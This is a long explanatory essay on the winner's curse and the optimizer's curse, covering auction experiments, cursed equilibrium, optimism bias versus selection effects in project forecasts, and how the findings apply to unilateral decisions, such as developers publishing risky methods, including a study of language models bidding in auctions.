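In the first experiment, published in 1983, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson held 48 auctions among MBA students at Boston University and gave no feedback until the experiment was over. The students bid on jars of coins and on paper clips that the experimenters would buy back at a few cents each. Unknown to the students, every jar was worth $8.00. According to Thaler, the students underestimated this value, with an average estimate of $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average.

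The auctions had between 4 and 26 bidders. Individual bids were about the same in large groups as in small ones, but winning bids were higher in large groups, as we would expect if nobody allows for the number of rivals. However, a few very high bids greatly raised the average winning bid, and people who bid like that might soon learn to bid less or run out of money.

### Auctions with feedback

Kagel, Levin and colleagues tested this by having people bid repeatedly for real money. They used the set-up of the earlier oil example with smaller sums, so anyone who bid their estimate minus the largest possible error could never lose money. After each auction, the bidders saw all the bids, all the estimates and the true value. They started with about $10 each and had to stop if they lost it all.

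| Bidders | Average profit per auction | Profit in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | −$2.57 | $1.90 |
| Some experience, groups of 3–4 | $4.32 | $7.48 |
| Some experience, groups of 6–7 | −$0.54 | $4.82 |
| Very experienced, groups of 4 | $3.37 | $6.77 |
| Very experienced, groups of 7 | $0.76 | $3.86 |

The size of the errors differed between experiments, so it is best to compare each profit with the equilibrium figure beside it.

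The first row covers the first nine auctions in each of 11 sessions. Winners lost money on average in ten of the sessions, and about 41 percent of the participants eventually went bankrupt. Overbidding was too widespread for a few reckless people to explain these losses. 59 percent of all bids, and 82 percent of the highest bids, were above the object's average value when the bidder's estimate is the highest.

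Hansen and Lott objected that overbidding might have been rational. A bidder with only a few dollars left can't lose more than that, so she may as well gamble. Kagel and Levin replied with simulations in which overbidding didn't pay even for someone with $4.50 left, and 48 of their 50 bidders always had at least that much. People also overbid more when they had many rivals, although the temptation to gamble should be strongest when there are few.

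### More rivals, higher bids

The bidders with some experience made 58 percent of the equilibrium profit in groups of three or four. When the same people bid in groups of six or seven, they lost money. More competition lowers profits in equilibrium too, but their profits fell almost twice as far as they would have in equilibrium. They bid more when they had more rivals, although the best strategy was to bid slightly less. The share of highest bids that were high enough to lose money on average rose from 19 to 54 percent.

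These bidders had apparently learned how much to bid in a small group without learning why. A similar failure would be dangerous among unilateral actors. Suppose four actors have learned to use their best threshold, 1.00, so that the chance that at least one of them takes an action with V* = −1 is 9 percent. If sixteen more actors join and everyone keeps using 1.00, that chance rises to 37 percent. With the best threshold for twenty actors, it would be 4 percent.

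People who had taken part in several sessions no longer lost money on average, even in groups of seven. But they made only half of the equilibrium profit in groups of four and a fifth of it in groups of seven, so they were still bidding too much.

Some of the improvement may come from selection rather than learning. Bankrupt bidders had to stop, and people who had lost money may have been less keen to come back, so the experienced groups probably contained fewer of the worst overbidders. Kagel's survey doesn't separate the two effects. Experiments in which everyone stays to the end help show how much people learn.

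### Buying a company

One such experiment used Samuelson and Bazerman's earlier puzzle about buying a company that is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its owners and 50 percent more to the buyer. When her offer is accepted, the buyer loses a quarter of the price on average, so she should offer nothing.

Most people overlook that the owners will refuse whenever the company is worth more to them than the offer. They reason that the company is worth $50 to its owners on average and therefore $75 to the buyer, so an offer somewhere in between seems to benefit both sides. Over 90 percent of Samuelson and Bazerman's participants made a positive offer, and most offered between $50 and $75. Offers were only slightly lower when real money was at stake.

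Sheryl Weiner, Bazerman and John Carroll then gave the problem to 69 MBA students at Northwestern University, 20 times each. After every round, the students saw the company's true value and their own profit or loss. Thaler reports that only five learned to offer $1 or less, and they did so by the eighth round on average. The others showed no sign of learning, and the average offer rose slightly towards the end.

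Feedback in this problem can be misleading. If a buyer offers $60 every time, the owners refuse in 40 percent of rounds, and she makes a profit in another 20 percent. She loses money in only the remaining 40 percent, but those losses average $30, while her gains average $15. When the owners refuse, she learns that the company was worth more than she offered, which may tempt her to offer more next time. To see that her offer loses money on average, she has to add up the results of many rounds instead of reacting to the latest one.

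### Does experience carry over?

Managers from construction firms did no better than students when Douglas Dyer, Kagel and Levin had them bid in laboratory auctions. The lowest bid won, as it usually does for building contracts. They ran the experiment because economists sometimes object that professionals would avoid the mistakes students make. The managers' firms could hardly have survived if they always bid this way, so Dyer and colleagues concluded that the managers had learned "situation specific rules of thumb" rather than the underlying principle, and these rules didn't help them in the laboratory.

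Harrison and List's *Naturally Occurring Markets and Exogenous Laboratory Experiments* tested the theory in real markets. Charness and Levin (2009) report in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* that experienced traders in that study mostly avoided the curse in a familiar role but often suffered from it in an unfamiliar one.

Feedback can even make people bid worse. In *The impact of language on decision-making* (2025), people who bid in a foreign language overbid less at first than those who bid in their native language. But as both groups saw how others bid over a series of auctions, they moved towards the naive bid.

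Kagel expects learning to be slower outside the laboratory, where feedback is weaker and a company's departments may work against each other. A geologist told him that when one oil company's bidding department cut its bids so much that it won very few tracts, the geologists, who wanted to drill, raised their estimates.

Dyer and colleagues expected the winner's curse to be strongest when a market is new, when participants change often, or when many of them take part only occasionally. A laboratory that decides only once whether to publish a dangerous method is in a similar position.

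### What mistake are people making?

In 2005, Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed an explanation they called *cursed equilibrium*. Cursed players correctly predict how often others will bid high or low, but they underestimate how much those bids depend on what the others know.

*Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (Chen, Eden and Wang, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which Alice and Bob bid for the combined contents of their two wallets. Each wallet is equally likely to hold any amount from $0 to $100, and each player sees only their own. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. Alice has $30 and expects Bob to have $50, so she bids $80. If Bob reasons in the same way, she wins only when he has less than $30, which means he has $15 on average when she wins, rather than $50. She loses $20 every time she wins, because Bob's bid includes $50 for her wallet, which holds only $30.

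In equilibrium, Alice would bid $60, twice what she has. Eyster and Rabin describe the strength of the error with a number from zero to one. At zero she bids $60, at one half $70, and at one $80. *An experimental study of a continuous Japanese-English auction for the wallet game* (Georgalos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2025) found that people also tended to bid the naive expected value in a version of this game with rising prices.

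Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri offered a different explanation in 2007, based on *level-k reasoning*. A level-0 bidder doesn't think strategically and may, for example, bid at random. A level-1 bidder assumes that everyone else is at level 0, a level-2 bidder assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. Random bids contain no information about what an object is worth, so a level-1 bidder doesn't lower their estimate of its value to account for winning.

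Both explanations attribute the mistake to people's beliefs about others. Charness and Levin tested them with a version of the company problem that involved no other people. A computer showed 100 cards, numbered from 0 to 99, and turned them face down. The participant made an offer and picked a card. If the offer was at least as high as the card's number, she paid the offer and received one and a half times the number. She should have offered zero, but average offers ranged from 29 to 39, depending on the instructions and the order of the tasks.

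These offers are close to what cursed equilibrium would predict if the computer counted as a seller. A fully cursed buyer knows that an offer of B dollars succeeds B percent of the time, but thinks she will get $75 on average whenever it does. She therefore offers $37.50, which maximises B × (75 − B).

A simpler version was harder to reconcile with the theory. Half of the cards were worth 0 and the other half 99. Any offer between the two wins only worthless cards, so the sensible options are 0 and 99. An offer of 99 is equally likely to gain 49.5 or lose 99. Cursed equilibrium and level-k reasoning both predict an offer of 0. Few people made offers in between, but many offered 99. When Charness and Levin described the same options to other people as plain lotteries, about 80 percent chose correctly. Apparently, most people don't want this gamble but fail to notice that they are taking it.

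Charness and Levin concluded that people find it hard to reason about what a future event would imply. Before making an offer, the buyer has to imagine that it succeeds and work out what that would imply about the card. Practice and explanation both helped. People who started with the 100-card version and had brief instructions offered zero 8 percent of the time. The figure was 21 percent for people who had first played 30 rounds of the simpler version, and 40 percent for those who had also received more detailed instructions. Nobody had to leave these sessions, so bankruptcies don't explain the improvement.

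Eyster and Rabin argue that cursed equilibrium can also describe people who simply fail to look for a link between others' actions and what those others know, without holding a false belief about them. Later evidence favours this reading. Nagel, Niederle and Vespa had people bid against computers that copied those people's own past bids. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) reports that people still made similar errors, which false beliefs about strangers can't explain.

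People might also overbid because they enjoy winning. Charles Holt and Roger Sherman tested this in 1994 by changing the range of possible values in the company problem. When the company was worth between $1.50 and $6.00 to its owners, the best offer was $3.00 and the naive offer was $3.56. When it was worth between $0.50 and $1.00, the best offer was $1.00 and the naive offer was $0.81, because a naive buyer doesn't realise that a higher offer would also get her better companies. People offered too much in the first case and too little in the second, so the thrill of winning can't be the main cause.

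### Can people be cursed without experience of others?

Cursed equilibrium assumes that people know how others tend to bid, but, as Eyster and Rabin acknowledged, anyone with enough experience to know that should have noticed their own losses. Cohen and Li remove this assumption. They start with every possible action and repeatedly eliminate those that a cursed player would never take, whatever she believed about how the other players would choose among their remaining actions.

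One of their examples closely resembles unilateral action. Two players decide whether to join a venture. Conditions are good three times in four. The first player knows whether they are good and joins only if they are. The second player doesn't know. If she joins and the first player has joined too, she gains 1. If she joins and he stays out, she loses 1 in good conditions and 5 in bad ones.

The first player stays out only when conditions are bad. If the second player joins, she will therefore gain 1 three times in four and lose 5 otherwise, an average loss of 0.5, so she should stay out. A cursed second player also knows that the first player will stay out one time in four, but she doesn't connect this with the conditions. She averages the losses across good and bad conditions and thinks she would lose only 2 if he stayed out, so she expects to gain 0.25 and joins. Like a naive actor, she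 ignores why someone else has held back.

For the laboratory games that Cohen and Li examine, their theory and cursed equilibrium make much the same predictions, so those experiments can't show which is right. But Cohen and Li's theory explains how people could make the mistake in a decision they face only once.

It also fits the evidence that inexperienced people are the most cursed. In a game like the one with the wallets, Christopher Avery and Kagel gave each of two bidders a number between 1 and 4, and the prize was worth the sum. A naive bidder adds 2.5 to her own number, while the symmetric equilibrium bid is double her number. When their number was 1, inexperienced bidders bid about 3.8 on average, more than the naive 3.5. Experienced bidders bid about 3.3, only a quarter of the way from 3.8 to the equilibrium bid of 2.

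*Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) connects these results with mistakes in other settings. Bidders, voters and traders all have to infer what other people know from an outcome, such as a winning bid or a market price. The paper's theory also covers the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors and the host opens one of the other two, which has no prize behind it. Switching to the remaining door improves her chances, but most people in an experiment by Daniel Friedman didn't switch.

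### What reduces the error?

People seem to do better when they can see what others decide instead of imagining it. In an ascending auction, bidders watch their rivals drop out as the price rises. Kagel reports that in inexperienced groups of seven, whose estimates could be off by up to $12, winners lost an average of $1.80 in ascending auctions and $3.75 in sealed-bid auctions. The bidders didn't need to understand the winner's curse for this to help. They seem to have combined their own estimates with the prices at which others dropped out, which comes close to pooling everyone's information.

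Revealing the most pessimistic estimate also helped. When the experimenters announced the lowest estimate before an ascending auction with six inexperienced bidders, an average loss of $1.55 became a gain of $1.56, although the difference was only weakly significant. In sealed-bid auctions with six or seven bidders, the same announcement lowered the price by $1.79, while the theory predicted a rise of $1.78. The theory assumes rational bidders, who already allow for the curse and bid less cautiously when they have more information. For bidders who suffer from the curse, the announcement mainly corrects the optimism of whoever was about to win.

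The error may also depend on what people are estimating. In most of these experiments, the value of a prize was uncertain. Ngangoué and Schotter (2022), in *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle*, made the probability uncertain instead. The two kinds of auction are strategically equivalent, but people overbid substantially only when the value was uncertain. Eissa, Rosmer and Yap reanalysed the data and confirmed the main results. Developers estimating the chance of a catastrophe might therefore be less prone to the curse than people bidding for a jar of coins.

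### AI models as bidders

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five language models in auctions based on the human experiments. In the common-value auctions, copies of the same model bid against each other for an object worth between $20 and $29. Like the human bidders, OpenAI's GPT-4o bid too much. When winners paid their own bids, they lost an average of $2.54 with four bidders and $5.55 with seven, and the share of winners who made a profit fell from 24 percent to zero.

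GPT-5-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, bid almost perfectly when each bidder knew the object's value to themselves. In common-value auctions, its bids were still far from the best strategy, though its error was about half the size of GPT-4o's. So a model can bid well when it knows the object's value and still not fully correct for the winner's curse.

GPT-4o also failed to improve over 15 rounds with feedback, but that test measured how far its bids were from the best ones, not its losses from the curse. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. If many copies of one model advised different actors, the copies' errors would probably also be more correlated than those of different people.

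### What about unilateral action itself?

No published experiment appears to have tested the unilateralist's curse, with either people or AI models. The closest evidence comes from auctions, the company problem and the jury experiments. In the jury experiments, people partly allowed for their votes mattering only in certain cases.

Auctions may exaggerate the problem. Bidders have a reason to bid more when they have more rivals, and they may raise their bids too much. Unilateral actors who want the same outcome have no such reason, so adding more of them might leave each one's threshold unchanged instead of lowering it. An actor who knows that others have considered the action and refused may also do better than a bidder, who has to imagine what winning would mean. But if she knows only that nobody has acted yet, she has to work out what that implies.

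Even a partial correction would be valuable. If five actors each set their threshold at half the best value, the chance that at least one of them takes an action with V* = −1 is about 26 percent, compared with 58 percent if they are naive and 8 percent if they correct fully.

An experiment could measure this directly. Each member of a group would receive a noisy estimate of a payment, positive or negative, that everyone gets if anyone presses a button. The experimenters would vary the size of the group. Naive participants would press whenever their estimate was positive. Under the earlier assumptions about values and errors, participants who corrected fully would press only if their estimate exceeded 0.54 standard deviations in a group of two, or 1.51 in a group of ten.

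## Are those who go ahead biased, or only selected?

People who take a risk often turn out to have been too optimistic about it. One explanation is *optimism bias*, which makes estimates too favourable on average before anyone chooses among them. It may come from temperament, incentives or poor planning habits. But even unbiased estimates look too optimistic if we check only those people acted on. In the jar auctions, the students underestimated the coins' value on average, yet the winners still paid too much.

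Both can happen at once. Suppose estimates are too high by an average of b, and the errors around that average are normal with a standard deviation of σ. The highest of n independent estimates then exceeds the true value by an average of:

b + σ × (expected highest of n standard normal errors)

If five developers' estimates each have a bias of $5 billion and a standard deviation of $10 billion, the highest estimate is expected to be too high by $5 billion plus $11.6 billion, or $16.6 billion. Bias accounts for 30 percent of that overestimate. It would account for all of the overestimate with one developer, but only 17 percent with a hundred.

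The bias also makes harmful actions more likely. If publication would do $10 billion of harm, a single developer publishes 31 percent of the time with the bias and 16 percent without it. With five developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 84 percent with the bias and 58 percent without it.

This bias is hard to detect by looking only at developers who publish. Suppose many developers each decide alone about a different publication, all equally harmful. An unbiased developer publishes only if it overestimates the value by more than $10 billion, so those that publish have overestimated by $15.3 billion on average. With the bias, the average is $16.4 billion. The bias nearly doubles the number of harmful publications but raises the average overestimate by only about 8 percent.

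### How unbiased people come to look optimistic

The selection argument is older than the name "optimizer's curse". Rasmusen, in "Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition" (1992), traces it to work Brown published in 1974 and 1978. Brown noted that the projects a firm adopts will seem to have been overestimated, because the firm doesn't adopt projects with low estimates. Harrison and March applied similar reasoning to organisations in "Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises" (1984). Roll's hubris hypothesis about takeovers, despite its name, also works with unbiased estimates.

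Managers tend to blame people instead. In a 1987 survey that Rasmusen cites, 80 percent of financial officers at large American companies thought that the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were too high. Of these, 37 percent thought the exaggeration was intentional and 36 percent blamed inexperience.

Rasmusen shows how a manager could see the same pattern even if her staff are honest and competent. Suppose a firm's current method earns 100, and possible new methods earn 90 on average. The new methods' true profits have a standard deviation of 15, and so do the errors in estimating them. New methods estimated to earn 110 will earn 100 on average, so the manager should reject any with a lower estimate. If the errors had a standard deviation of 40, she should reject any with an estimate below 171. She could learn to be this cautious by trial and error, while wrongly believing that "My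 staff get emotionally attached to the projects they research."

Estimates of one's own ability can mislead in a similar way. Most people rate themselves as better drivers than average, which could be rational even though it looks like overconfidence. *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) cites work by Benoît and Dubra that shows this. For example, suppose half of all drivers are good and never crash, while 40 percent of the others have had a crash. Then 80 percent of drivers have never crashed, and each of them should think they have a 62.5 percent chance of being a good driver.

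### When people start from different beliefs

In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, Van den Steen (2004) considers people who reason correctly but have different priors. Each chooses the action that seems most likely to succeed, and is more likely to choose an action whose chances they overestimate than one whose chances they underestimate.

Suppose someone can pursue a goal in ten ways, and her estimate of each one's chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. An observer's estimates vary in the same way but are independent of hers. She picks the way she rates highest, and on average she gives it a 91 percent chance of success, while the observer gives it 50 percent. With two ways to choose from, her average would be 67 percent, and with only one it would be 50 percent, the same as the observer's. So she seems more overconfident when she has more options.

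The same mechanism can explain other apparent biases. Someone who picks the method she thinks best will expect to do better than people who chose differently, because she thinks their methods are worse. If she fails, she will tend to blame outside causes, since she still believes she chose well. Van den Steen (2011), in *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents*, adds that people give too much weight to information whose precision they overestimate, so they also tend to overestimate the precision of their final estimates.

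Shrinkage doesn't solve this problem, because it pulls a person's estimate towards her own prior, and here the priors differ. Much depends on whether she should treat the observer's disagreement as evidence. Bostrom and colleagues cite Robert Aumann's proof that ideal reasoners with the same prior can't disagree if they all know one another's conclusions. If her prior differs from the observer's for no good reason, she should treat the difference as another source of error. Van den Steen's result is then close to the optimizer's curse.

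### Do cost overruns prove deception?

Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues have collected much of the evidence that large construction projects cost more and deliver less than planners forecast. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) reports that cost overruns and benefit shortfalls of 50 percent are common. In other work, Flyvbjerg argued that honest errors would be spread more evenly around zero, so promoters must be misrepresenting their projects.

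Eliasson and Fosgerau object that honest mistakes would be spread around zero only if governments built every project or chose among them without looking at the forecasts. To test how large the selection effect could be, they used 461 road and rail projects that competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010 to 2021. They treated the official costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and selected the 100 projects with the highest estimated benefit-cost ratios.

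The selected projects' costs and benefits were each about 15 percent worse than forecast when the errors had a standard deviation of 30 percent, and about 30 percent worse when it was 50 percent. The gap grew with stiffer competition. With a standard deviation of 40 percent and only one project in ten selected, costs were almost 40 percent higher than forecast. Average overruns in 21 earlier studies ranged from zero to 50 percent, so selection alone could explain overruns of the usual size.

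The simulation doesn't show that selection actually explains them. Eliasson and Fosgerau had no outcomes for rejected projects, and they say there is substantial evidence that some promoters deceive. The abstract of *How (In)Accurate Is Cost-Benefit Analysis?* reports "overwhelming statistical significance" against the assumption that forecasts are accurate and unbiased, based on the largest dataset of its kind. But a sample of completed projects can't settle this dispute, however large it is, because it includes only projects that someone selected.

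Smith and Winkler showed that there is no disappointment on average if forecasters have already shrunk their estimates using the right prior. Eliasson and Fosgerau therefore go slightly too far when they say that any selection influenced by noisy forecasts will produce a bias. Persistent disappointment suggests that somebody is making a mistake, perhaps in how they use the estimates, even if every raw estimate is honest and unbiased.

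### Evidence of bias where nobody is selected

In 1993 Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguished two ways of forecasting. Someone who takes the *inside view* imagines how a project will unfold from its details, while someone who takes the *outside view* asks how similar projects turned out. Their example was a team, including Kahneman, that took eight years to write a school curriculum in Israel. Its members had each estimated that the work would take between 18 and 30 months. But when one of them, an expert on curricula, was asked about similar teams, he recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years.

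Selecting the most optimistic member can't explain this error, because everyone's estimate was far too low. But the members' errors may have been correlated, and this was only one project, which Kahneman and Lovallo may have chosen because it went so badly.

A study of students writing theses avoids both problems. In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross reported that 37 psychology students expected to need 34 more days on average to finish their theses, but took 56. All the students had to write a thesis, so the sample wasn't limited to projects approved because of low estimates.

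Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo's 1999 experiment tested overconfidence about skill. Participants decided at the same time whether to enter a market with a fixed capacity. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that capacity, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. With a capacity of four, for example, a group of nine entrants broke even overall, and a larger group lost money. Ranks depended on chance in some rounds and on skill at puzzles or trivia in others.

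More people entered when ranks depended on skill than when they depended on chance, so a taste for gambling can't be the whole explanation. The effect was strongest among people who had volunteered after hearing that skill would matter. Like a naive actor, they seemed to ignore how the group had been selected, forgetting that the others had volunteered for the same reason. But the experiment doesn't show that people overrate themselves on average, because even if their self-assessments were unbiased but noisy, those who overrated themselves would be the ones who entered.

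### How to tell bias from selection

The best way to tell bias from selection is to check the forecasts for rejected options as well as chosen ones. Suppose a planner has several equally good projects, and the errors in her estimates have a standard deviation of one. The table shows the average error in her estimates if she has no bias and chooses the project with the highest estimate, if she has a bias of 0.5 but chooses at random, and if she has that bias and chooses the highest.

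| | Selection only | Bias only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen project, out of five | +1.16 | +0.50 | +1.66 |
| The four rejected projects | −0.29 | +0.50 | +0.21 |
| All five projects | 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Chosen project, out of twenty | +1.87 | +0.50 | +2.37 |
| Chosen project, out of five, with half the noise | +0.58 | +0.50 | +1.08 |

The average error across all the projects equals the bias, and the rest of the chosen project's error comes from selection. If there is no bias, the rejected projects are better on average than they looked. The selection effect grows with the number of options and the noise, while the bias stays the same.

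In *From Noise to Bias*, Feiler and Tong (2022) used five experiments to study how people forecast demand for new products. They argue that people interpret noisy information noisily, then use that interpretation as their forecast without allowing for the uncertainty. People's forecasts are unbiased for products considered alone, but when they choose among products, they overestimate demand for the ones they choose. This suggests that the overestimate comes from selection, combined with a failure to correct for it.

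*Curb Your Enthusiasm*, from the Tuck School of Business, illustrates Feiler's work with a manager whose demand estimates for five products range from 35,000 to 58,000 units. She plans to produce 58,000 units of the most promising one. If the estimates average 46,500 and half of their variance is noise, she should expect to sell only about 52,000.

*What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2014) reports that software projects overrun by about 30 percent on average. A client who picks the lowest bid will tend to pick a developer who has underestimated the work. Normally, nobody finds out how long the losing bidders would have taken, but in an experiment that Jørgensen describes in *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects*, 20 developers estimated the same five tasks and then completed them all. Lower estimates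 carried a higher risk of an overrun, and selection could explain a large part of the overruns. Evidence from real projects was consistent with this but had other possible explanations.

Oil leases allow a similar comparison, because drilling reveals a tract's value, which can be checked against the losing companies' estimates as well as the winner's. The evidence of optimism bias at Texaco came from an analysis that included the tracts it had lost.

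Researchers also need estimates that people made before choosing. *When deciding creates overconfidence* examines whether deciding makes people, including entrepreneurs, more confident. If it does, people interviewed afterwards may overrate what they chose even if their original estimates were accurate.

Most rejected road and railway projects are never built, so their forecasts can't be compared with outcomes. Eliasson and Fosgerau therefore suggest a test that needs only completed projects. A poor project needs a large error in its favor to win approval, so selection should make the overestimates largest for the projects that turned out worst. A bias that was the same for every project would not produce this pattern by itself. However, bad luck during construction would, because it makes a project turn out worse and also widens the gap between forecast and outcome. A better test would check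 cost estimates made after a project was approved. If those are also too low, selection at the approval stage can't be the reason.

### How selection and bias feed each other

Those who go ahead may be selected partly for their bias. Suppose people's biases average zero with a standard deviation of one, and each estimate also has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one. Among five people, the one with the highest estimate then overestimates by 1.64 on average, half because of bias and half because of chance. If the same person assessed a new action, the expected overestimate would be 0.82, because the bias would persist but the random error would not. Finding that founders are more optimistic than other people therefore doesn't show that people in general are too optimistic.

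Selection can also give people a real bias. Jehiel (2018), in *Investment strategy and selection bias*, considers investors who judge a project by looking up past projects that gave the same impression, but who can see only those that somebody carried out.

Suppose an investor has a mediocre impression of a project that costs $105. Half of all projects that give her this impression return $120 and half return $80, so they return $100 on average and she should decline. But her records include only the projects that other investors carried out. Those investors had different information, and they carried out 80 percent of the good projects and 20 percent of the bad ones. The projects in her records therefore returned $112 on average, so she invests, expecting to gain $7, and loses $5 on average. The better the other investors' judgement was, the more she overestimates the return.

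Learning from experience can also leave a group underconfident on average. Lemoine (2025) shows that even rational people misjudge their own ability on average. If luck affects results equally however hard people try, their results reveal more about their ability when they try hard. People who overrate themselves try harder, so they discover their mistake sooner than people who underrate themselves.

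### Why pessimism is a weak cure

If optimism makes the curse worse, pessimism should reduce it. titotal tested this in the charity simulations, using thirty programmes and the larger error spread of 200 lives per million dollars. For the top-ranked programme's estimate to be accurate, the evaluator's estimates had to be too low by about 350 lives on average, though even the best programme saved only about 200. An evaluator this pessimistic would underestimate roughly 95 percent of programmes and expect the typical one to do great harm.

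Even then, the evaluator would choose the same programme as before, because subtracting 350 from every estimate leaves their order unchanged. The right amount of pessimism also depends on the number of options. It would be about 275 lives with ten programmes and about 450 with a hundred.

Unilateral actors have the same problem. In the model, being pessimistic by 1.13 standard deviations has exactly the same effect as using a threshold of 1.13, the best one for five actors. But a pessimistic temperament stays the same when more actors join, while a threshold can be changed. Bostrom and colleagues point out that pessimism therefore only postpones the problem as the group grows. With that much pessimism, the chance that at least one actor takes an action with V* = −1 is 8 percent for five actors, 28 percent for twenty and 81 percent for a hundred. A lone actor with the same pessimism would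 miss more than half of the actions with V* = +1.

### What each remedy leaves in place

Training people to be less optimistic would reduce their bias without removing the selection effect. Suppose five developers each overestimate the value of publishing by half a standard deviation on average. The table shows the chance, with and without this bias, that a publication with V* = −1 goes ahead.

| | Anyone may publish, naively | Anyone may publish, with a threshold of 1.13 | Majority vote |
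|---|---|---|---|
| With the bias | 84% | 23% | 17% |
| Without the bias | 58% | 8% | 3% |

In this example, correcting for selection helps more than removing the bias, but neither is enough alone. A majority vote helps less against optimism that all the voters share. If the shared bias were larger than the harm, most voters would favour the action, and adding voters would make a wrong decision more likely.

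Governments that know how much past projects overran can add a standard percentage, or "uplift", to cost estimates. The past projects went through a selection process too, so their average overrun reflects both bias and selection. An uplift can therefore correct the budget without anyone knowing how much each contributed. But Eliasson and Fosgerau point out that applying the same uplift to every project doesn't change how the projects rank. To choose projects better, planners need different uplifts for types of project with different overrun records.

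Eliasson and Fosgerau also warn that a stricter standard for approval increases the gap between forecasts and outcomes. This is true when values and errors are normal, but it can be false if a few projects are far better than the rest. Suppose values and errors are both normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If a planner approves every project with an estimate above zero, the approved projects are worth 0.56 on average and fall short of their estimates by an average of 0.56. If she raises the threshold to one, both figures rise to 0.92. Someone who judged the stricter standard only by the shortfall would think it had failed, although the approved projects are better on average.

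A bidder can correct for selection without knowing its own bias. Jørgensen recommends that software companies imagine their bid was the lowest of ten and ask whether they would still want the contract. A developer deciding whether to publish something could similarly imagine that nine others had decided against it. To measure its bias as well, the developer would need to record its estimates for everything it considered publishing and later compare them with the true values. It may never learn the true values for work it decided not to publish.
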